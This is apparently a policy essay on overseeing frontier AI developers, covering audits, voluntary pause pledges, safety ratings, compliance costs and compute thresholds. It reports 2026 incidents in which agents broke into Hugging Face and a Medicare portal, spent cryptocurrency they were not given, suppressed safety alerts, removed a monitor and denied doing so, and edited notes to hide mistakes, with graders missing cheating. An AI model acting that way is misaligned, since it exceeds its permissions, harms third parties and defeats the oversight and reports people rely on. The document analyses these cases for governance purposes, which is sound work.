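By December 2025, outsiders were checking developers more, but they mainly checked technical matters such as dangerous capabilities and information security. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone checked how developers made decisions or whether they complied with their own safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their management of systemic risk and report the results to the board or an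 equivalent body, but it lets them choose who does the assessment.

It is hard to decide how often to audit. Developers were releasing a major model roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who tested one model a year would miss about two releases in three. The results would also go out of date quickly, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Rules about who can stop a launch change much less often, so Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different things at different intervals. They also suggest having a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

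### When the developer is its own deployer

When a developer runs an unreleased agent on its own computers, the developer's internal oversight is the only check, because no deployer, such as a hospital or software firm, can switch the agent off or reduce its permissions.

Models in internal use can also be more dangerous than those on sale. A developer that wants to know whether a model can break into computers has to let it try, and may turn off some safeguards to get an accurate result. ARI points to evidence that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds in internal use before the public has access to them. An escaped agent may also harm people who never dealt with the developer and so had no contract in which to demand precautions.

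### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during tests of their hacking ability. They downloaded four private code repositories, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally (Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and made the incident public on 21 July.

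OpenAI reported what it found quickly but was slow to find it. Its agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed Hugging Face's systems as early as 13 May, 59 days before the main attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. An independent researcher in Germany discovered the extent of this activity in September. There was no evidence that the agents had got into the systems in May, and OpenAI said it had already disclosed the event. But it has also accepted that some early signals should have led it to act sooner. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's staff learned their agents were responsible only after an outside safety group had found the activity.

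A breach in Australia took much longer to come out. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to describe what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 29 days after that.

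OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts, according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent its email to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. The government was slow as well. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information as "not particularly sensitive" (WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*). But the agent could presumably have done the same to a system that held more sensitive information.

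By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Most of them were from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, on 26 June, a model under test spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers hadn't given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

In another case, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. A second model, which OpenAI used to grade the agent's work, did not consistently flag the behaviour. Yoshua Bengio has argued that when a grader misses cheating, the agent still gets the reward, which makes it more likely to cheat again. If so, a developer that uses a poor grader may be training its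 agents to misbehave.

OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning. These measures are sensible, but a developer could have thought of them before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who had asked in April what share of test runs OpenAI was monitoring would probably have found the gap.

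The monitoring also had weaknesses, because the agents it covered could interfere with it. On 3 October an agent told not to send workplace messages decided that the instruction also applied to safety alerts, and suppressed them. Three days later another agent removed a safety monitor while copying some code, then wrongly denied it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI did not class either case among its most severe. The company is making its monitors harder to disable and testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight, but has no satisfying explanation yet. CNA adds that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off.

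### Grok's images

The developer and deployer of a publicly sold product can also belong to the same group. xAI, which makes the Grok model, merged in 2025 with the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often posted the altered images in public replies.

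On 9 January 2026 the company restricted image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Less than a week later it said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. By then several governments had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

Grok did what its users requested, unlike OpenAI's agents, which did things that nobody had asked for. The misuse was easy to foresee, and many other developers already refused to generate nude images of anyone. At X, the same group decided whether to disconnect the image generator and whether to fix it. An independent social network might have disconnected it on the first day and demanded a fix, because the scandal would have damaged its own business for another company's benefit.

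The xAI episode can't show what public outrage would have achieved alone. The company changed its product within about three weeks, faster than most regulators finish an investigation, which could count in favor of relying on public pressure. But its first response left the feature available to paying customers, and governments were already threatening penalties by the time of its second.

### Promises to pause

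Developers' most important voluntary commitments were to pause development and deployment if safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. According to Schuett, the early safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained such commitments. Because a pause would be extremely costly, Schuett worried that staff would persuade themselves that their measures were adequate, but the companies instead rewrote the commitments.

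In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and that some companies now made pausing conditional on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

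A conditional promise to pause is defensible, because if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead and the public may be no safer. But when every company waits for the others, nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. A rule that binds all of them would solve this problem, as it does for the two companies in Laufer and colleagues' model. Some developers seem to agree. In September, Altman and the heads of other major AI companies urged the United Nations to find a way to regulate the technology.

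On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

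The training delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than any promise, because delay costs a company money. But smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic alone decides how long its measures last, and it could abandon them as easily as it dropped the earlier commitment. The temptation will be strongest if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

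### How outsiders rate developers

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest independent rating of developers' practices. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded every company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

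Anthropic came first with 2.66 points out of a possible 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). That gave Anthropic a C+ and the other two a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute graded the six areas as follows:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
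|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All three leading companies did better at publishing information than at assessing risks. The institute's advice to each company illustrates the governance grades. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model was widely used inside the company, rather than afterwards. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of senior executives. Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing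 policy but enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

The grades may understate some developers' safeguards. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral said the framework didn't suit its approach of publishing models openly. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so some of their low marks may result from not answering rather than from missing safeguards. The institute campaigns for stricter law, so it has an interest in low scores, although the experts set the grades.

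A rating that relies largely on published documents can also miss what happens inside a company. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence three weeks after OpenAI's agents had begun probing Hugging Face, but the reviewers had no way of knowing about the probing. Their advice on internal use addressed the right problem, but readers could not have foreseen that problem from the C+ grade.

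### Whether outside pressure is enough

Companies have commercial reasons to be careful. Schuett notes that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Few regulators could impose a fine of that size. Customers can also now compare models more easily. In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, to help users and decision-makers choose between models (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). A separate tracker found large differences in how safely leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst (Whitehead, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 2026).

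Insurers could add to this pressure by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. They would have to see a developer's internal controls to set a fair price, which might make them better informed than customers. But they would also need a record of past losses, which hardly exists for this kind of accident. And no insurer could plausibly cover a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

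All these pressures work best on visible failures that hurt someone who pays the developer. Bard's mistakes were public within hours, but the May probing of Hugging Face stayed largely hidden for four months. OpenAI said the July attack had not affected its customers' data, its products or its services, so customers had little selfish reason to leave. Ratings of finished models don't fill this gap, because they exclude research models that only the developer's staff can use.

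Defenders of the voluntary approach can fairly reply that the public knows about most of these incidents because OpenAI published them. It found the Medicare breach by searching its own records for misbehaviour. In September it published cases of agents editing their own notes to include instructions to hide mistakes, apparently without any statute requiring it to. It also said then that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). A company that faced a fine for every incident might search its records less eagerly.

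The disclosures are selective, however. OpenAI said its earlier ones had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. Under its new framework, it prioritizes new mechanisms and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. OpenAI might therefore never disclose a common failure if researchers learned nothing new from it. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

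It is also uncertain whether a legal duty would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice and already had duties under the AI Act. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Act may not cover tests at all. California's law was also in force, but it set no standard for isolating a test.

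Duties to document risks, without penalties or minimum standards, did not stop the agents in these incidents. The incidents don't show how a stricter law would have worked. A rule requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests and monitor every run would have addressed the fault, but it is unclear whether legislators would have thought to write one before July, since OpenAI knew far more about its test environment than they did and still left the gap.

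### Evidence that would decide between the two views

If voluntary oversight is improving, developers should find a growing share of incidents before outsiders do, and find them sooner. It would be misleading to infer such an improvement from OpenAI's list, even though the company took months to discover some of the June cases and had published an October case within ten days. A list published in mid-October can include an October incident only if the company found it almost at once. Any that it missed will appear later or not at all. A fair comparison would measure what share of the May incidents and what share of the October ones OpenAI had found within, say, 30 days, and would have to wait until next year for the slow discoveries to come in.

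Decisions that hurt a developer commercially are also informative. If Anthropic kept its models back after a rival released a stronger one, that would be good evidence that a developer can restrain itself without a law. If it resumed early and its filters were no better, the February decision would look like the more reliable guide. It would also help to know whether any developer's auditors or risk officers have ever stopped a launch against the chief executive's wishes, but outsiders can't find that out unless the company tells them or a regulator has the right to ask.

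The index gives one hint that law changes behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The reviewers still found that these frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority, so the deadlines may have improved the companies' documents more than their safety practices. The AI Act also applies to the companies that came top, so Mistral's last place doesn't show that European law has failed.

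New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will allow a better test from January 2027. Researchers could compare how quickly the same company reports incidents that the law covers and incidents that it doesn't. If only the covered reports became faster, the law would probably be the cause. If both improved equally, reputation or experience would be the more likely cause, and the case for more reporting duties would be weaker.

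## What developer duties cost, and whether the rules age too fast

A duty on developers is over-regulation if it costs more than the harm it prevents, or if somebody else could provide the same safety more cheaply. The only cost that counts is what the duty adds to what developers would spend without it. If a developer would test its models for hacking ability anyway, a law that requires the test adds little except paperwork.

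Suppose ten developers each spend $50 million a year on safety work that they would otherwise skip, for a total of $500 million. If this work lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents $500 million of expected damage and breaks even. If it lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it costs ten times what it saves. Nobody can measure the risk of such an accident that precisely, so any estimate of the benefit depends largely on judgement. The costs are easier to estimate, but few people have tried.

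### Estimates of compliance costs

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a policy group that wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were then discussing. The group estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, which it considered the most demanding version, using published salaries, expert interviews and the costs of similar checks on cars and medical devices.

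For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the estimate assumes that five extra staff spend three months on internal testing at San Francisco salaries, which costs about €362,500. An outside evaluation adds about €101,000, and documentation and a quality management system add another €360,000. The total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total rises only to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of almost €2 billion.

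These percentages probably understate the burden. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips against a single model, although a developer can reuse them for the next one. It also assumed staff costs of €41.4 million a year for every model, based on half of OpenAI's staff spending in 2022. The same compliance bill is a smaller percentage of a larger investment. The estimate has no separate item for protecting a model's weights against theft, which the final Act requires for the most capable models, and it leaves out the cost of delay.

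The EU's Code of Practice gives no cost figure. It says only that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Supervising developers also costs taxpayers money. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. At €100,000 each, they would cost €16 million a year.

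There are even fewer good estimates for the US state laws. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature considered costs to the state and described the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules as unknown but potentially significant. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* warns that compliance estimates are notoriously unreliable. It instead used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate the hours that two other sets of rules would require. This method is cheap and easy to repeat, but the chatbots' guesses aren't evidence of what companies actually spend.

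California made its law less costly for developers before passing it. SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the new law extended the reporting deadline to 15 days and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. The new law also does not require annual audits. For a model whose computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

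### A large developer and a small one

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to compliance, safety and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If this comes to 150 people at $1 million each per year, the annual cost would be $150 million. That is around 100 times The Future Society's estimate for a 10^26 model, but less than 0.2% of what Anthropic raised. The law didn't impose this cost, since Anthropic made the change voluntarily, but the example suggests that serious safeguards take far more than five people and three months, and that a large developer can afford them.

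Delays could cost a large developer much more than staffing does. If a new model would add $5 billion to its annual revenue, each week of delay defers about $96 million, and six weeks defer about $577 million. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to get government approval before release, so their laws cause a delay only if a developer's own assessment takes longer than the rest of its preparations. A licensing system could cause much longer delays.

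Suppose a startup with 20 employees trains a model using 10^24 operations. With The Future Society's figures for hardware and energy, but €5 million for staff, the model would cost about €24.3 million. The full €824,000 would be 3.4% of that, and the startup would need a quarter more staff while the tests lasted.

The final AI Act doesn't require all this work from the startup, because its model is well below the threshold for systemic risk. The startup does need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The Future Society assumed that documentation for a high-risk system costs €20,000 to €30,000, which would be about 0.1% of the startup's investment. The copyright policy and the summary would cost extra. The startup would have no duties under SB 53.

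A startup that crossed the EU's higher threshold would have a stronger complaint, because that threshold doesn't depend on revenue. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says many models above it are much smaller than the well-known ones, and that their developers' compliance costs are rising significantly. Fines can also be harsher for small companies. Christoph explains that the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A startup with €10 million in annual turnover could in theory be fined more than that, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

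### Startups and open-weight developers

In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, who invests in AI startups for the firm, said that writing an impact report would substantially slow down the kind of small company he worries about. Some of these companies have seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. A team that small may still have raised more than $100 million and spent much of it on computing.

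This fairly describes a small company's difficulties, but the laws on frontier developers don't cover most such companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the California and New York laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and neither is meant for small developers. New York also exempts universities doing academic research. A startup that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but had less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties under California's law. *SB 53 FAQs*, written in support of an earlier draft of the bill, answered the startup objection in much the same way.

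Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue thresholds because revenue shows that a product has reached the market and that its maker can probably pay for lawyers. But they object that one company reached an annual run rate of $500 million in about 15 months with few employees, and that California's SB 53 would put it in the same category as Google. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that SB 53 instead counts actual revenue in the previous calendar year. The company would also need to have trained a model above the compute threshold, so a firm that earned $500 million by selling a coding assistant built on someone else's hosted model wouldn't be covered.

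Companies that start from an open-weight model have a better argument. The state laws count the computing used for both the original training and any later fine-tuning. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^23 of its own. The total is over the threshold, although the startup did less than a thousandth of the work. The startup may not know the total, because publishers of open models often don't disclose how much computing they used. a16z asks whether the law should count the startup's operations, the original developer's or both. A legislature could count only the startup's, much as the EU does in testing whether a modification used more than a third of the original computing.

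Appenzeller also says that American companies have become slower to publish open models, partly because they fear lawsuits. Liability is a more plausible deterrent than paperwork, because the EU exempts most open-weight developers from its documentation duties, while a developer that has published its weights can't withdraw them if someone sues. The Future of Life Institute's proposal to keep such a developer liable for five years would strengthen that deterrent. But the EU's duties haven't stopped open-weight releases altogether. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, three days after those duties began to apply, though that doesn't show how many other releases companies abandoned.

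### Why compute thresholds age

A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate before training starts how much computing a model will need, and so whether the law will apply. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that computing is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. As technology changes, a fixed threshold can cover too many models or miss dangerous ones.

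A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models because chips improve. Appenzeller called any fixed number in a law "a time bomb", since AI chips had become about 1,000 times faster in ten years. He put the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at four quadrillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 790 years to perform 10^26 operations. Another thousandfold improvement would cut that to less than ten months. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. A $500 million revenue test solves most of this problem because it excludes hobbyists, however fast their chips are.

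The opposite problem is harder to solve. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects within months. These models also perform better when given more time to think about a question, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing this takes. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws around the world relied on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the path to more capable models.

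It's also unclear what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing it used to generate artificial training data, or count computing twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a developer uses one model to find a more efficient design for the next, should the first model's computing count toward the second's total? Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their totals just below the threshold.

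The problem has since worsened. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. A law based only on the computing used to train each model would therefore miss some of the most capable models.

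Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to limit pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the comparison for OpenAI's models, using a capability index that Anthropic maintains:

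| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. A computing threshold that gives most weight to pre-training has a similar weakness. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that even GPT-5 used less computing in pre-training than the model before it.

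Lowering the threshold would help, but it could burden smaller developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Kaplan's disclosure four days later cast doubt on that comparison, at least for Anthropic's models. Sacks's concern about smaller developers is more reasonable, since 10^25 operations will keep getting cheaper. Whether the law would cover those developers depends on how it defines a large developer.

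Legislators have tried to write thresholds that adapt. Bullock and colleagues compare two versions of SB 1047. Besides models above a computing threshold, the May 2024 version covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it could have covered a small but capable model. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed this performance test and added a requirement that a model cost more than $100 million. This exempted cheaper models, including any that were dangerous. The final version would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million figure.

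SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates every year, and the European Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the EU's threshold. Both provisions weaken the objection that the rules age too fast, but they depend on officials acting quickly. A regulator also has to learn that a small model is dangerous before designating it, and developers have a reason not to run a test if they know a dangerous result will bring them under the law.

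### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies. Their illustrative wording would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. OpenAI would have been covered as a company, however much computing o1-mini used. They expect the companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than the models, and think legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

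The law could then deal with risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to guard a secret algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than separately, such as a skilled agent that lacks information about making biological weapons and a weaker model that has the information but can't plan.

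A company-based law wouldn't need to define a "new model" either. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so requiring a report for each new model can lead to arguments about which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies a company has found in its systems, with extra reports before decisions that could greatly increase either. They leave open how strict the law should be, and the same threshold could trigger anything from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

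A company could try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by looking at who controls the companies. Such a scheme would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

A more serious weakness is that the law wouldn't cover a cheap but dangerous model, such as one that helped amateurs make biological weapons, if the company that built it spent only $200 million a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if many such models exist. They suggest that a different company-based rule might work if only a few firms made them, but beyond that they mainly recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient. A spending threshold can also become outdated, because progress that lets a developer use less computing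 also lets it spend less money.

Their wording also has to define which research counts, and its reference to reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition" is something lawyers could argue about as easily as they do about computing. A mixed rule could reduce the gaps. It might cover any company that spent $1 billion or had trained one model above a compute threshold, and apply to everything risky the company did. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step.

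### When rules on use cost more

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use can burden far more firms than developer duties do, though opponents of those duties often present rules on use as the lighter alternative. Their main example is Texas's HB 1709, a bill that covered simple data-sorting programs as well as general-purpose models and might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement.

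Slower adoption of AI might have been a bigger burden than the paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that companies would have let only senior managers decide how to use AI, because every use could create a legal duty. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who finds that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology often come from its spread through many businesses. A clerk who finds a better way to handle invoices with a language model may not pursue it if head office has to approve a risk plan first.

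California has considered a similar bill, AB 1018, on automated systems that make important decisions about people. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) estimated that the bill could cost a covered firm between $2 million and $6 million over ten years. The estimate came from four language models, so it's no more than a rough guess. The state's water board warned that the bill's definition of these systems might include Excel workbooks.

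Even so, the total cost of a rule depends on how many firms it covers. If ten frontier developers each spent $10 million a year to comply with a law, they would spend $1 billion over a decade. At Rinehart's lower figure, a rule on use would cost as much once it covered 500 firms. Far more firms than that in California use software to help make decisions about people.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems raise the same concern. In 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for one system would cost roughly $600,000 to start and then $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) modelled a fairly small AI company with 150 employees, annual revenue of €23.2 million and a research budget of €3.4 million. The initial cost in the German estimate would be about a sixth of that company's annual research budget.

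This evidence doesn't show that rules on use are always expensive. The German estimate covers firms that provide high-risk systems, and a bank that only uses one has fewer duties. Texas dropped HB 1709 and in 2025 passed a much narrower law, HB 149, which mainly forbids building or using AI for certain deliberately harmful purposes. Enforcing existing fraud law, as a16z prefers, would cost honest companies little. The counter-charge is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace developer duties with broad paperwork for deployers, but not to someone who opposes both.

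### Evidence from the EU's privacy law

Laws on AI models are too new for anyone to measure their effect on innovation. The nearest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new apps. Some of the apps that were never released might have become popular, since it is hard to predict which new apps will succeed. The study estimated that the benefit to users would fall by about a third in the long run.

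GDPR also seems to have helped large suppliers at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising.

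A later study of ordinary companies, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), found that GDPR caused EU firms to store 26% less data than comparable American firms. The effect on their costs was similar to a 20% increase in the price of data.

These large effects justify caution about broad technology laws. But GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data in Europe, whereas the EU's strictest AI duties apply to about ten developers. Two people making an app had to comply with GDPR, but they don't have to write a safety framework if they build the app on a hosted model. GDPR is therefore a better guide to the possible effects of rules for deployers than to the effects of duties on frontier developers.

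One of its effects could still apply to model developers. Websites may have kept Google's services because a large supplier seemed safer when the law was uncertain. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one from the developer with the larger legal department. Clear, standard documentation would make this less likely, because a small developer could show that it had done the same work.

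Enforcement also differs. Christoph explains that 27 national authorities enforce GDPR, some of them understaffed, with inconsistent results, while only the Commission fines developers of general-purpose models. Companies should therefore face fewer conflicting interpretations. The three GDPR studies measured the law's harm to businesses and users but not the value of the privacy people gained, so they can't show that the law did more harm than good.

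### What developers did in Europe

The most direct evidence of over-regulation would be useful models that companies kept out of Europe because of the AI Act. The best-known cases came before the Act's duties for model developers began in August 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute was with privacy regulators over training data. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. These decisions show that European law can delay AI products.

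Most leading developers, though not Meta, had agreed to sign the Code of Practice before the duties began, and they kept selling their models in the EU afterwards. GGI Global Alliance's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) presents Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example of a company adapting to the Act. But the model is exceptionally good at hacking, which gave Anthropic another good reason to restrict it. Anthropic did not attribute its later pause in general releases to European rules either.

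The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, so companies may not yet have felt the full effect of the AI Act. A better test would compare each model's European and US release dates, for models released before and after the duties began. Researchers would need to separate the Act's effect from that of privacy and competition law, perhaps by comparing models that the strictest duties cover with slightly smaller ones that they don't. This test would leave out startups that never opened because their founders expected trouble.

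### Do large developers want rules that shut out rivals?

When companies ask the government to regulate them, people reasonably suspect that they want to keep competitors out. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. According to the commentator Amuse on X, Vice President Vance said in September 2026 that he was uneasy about frontier companies asking for the rules. OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the Frontier Act at the time.

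If an audit costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 million spends 10%. If only three firms are qualified to do the audit and each has a nine-month waiting list, the large company can keep one permanently on contract, but the small one may run out of money while it waits.

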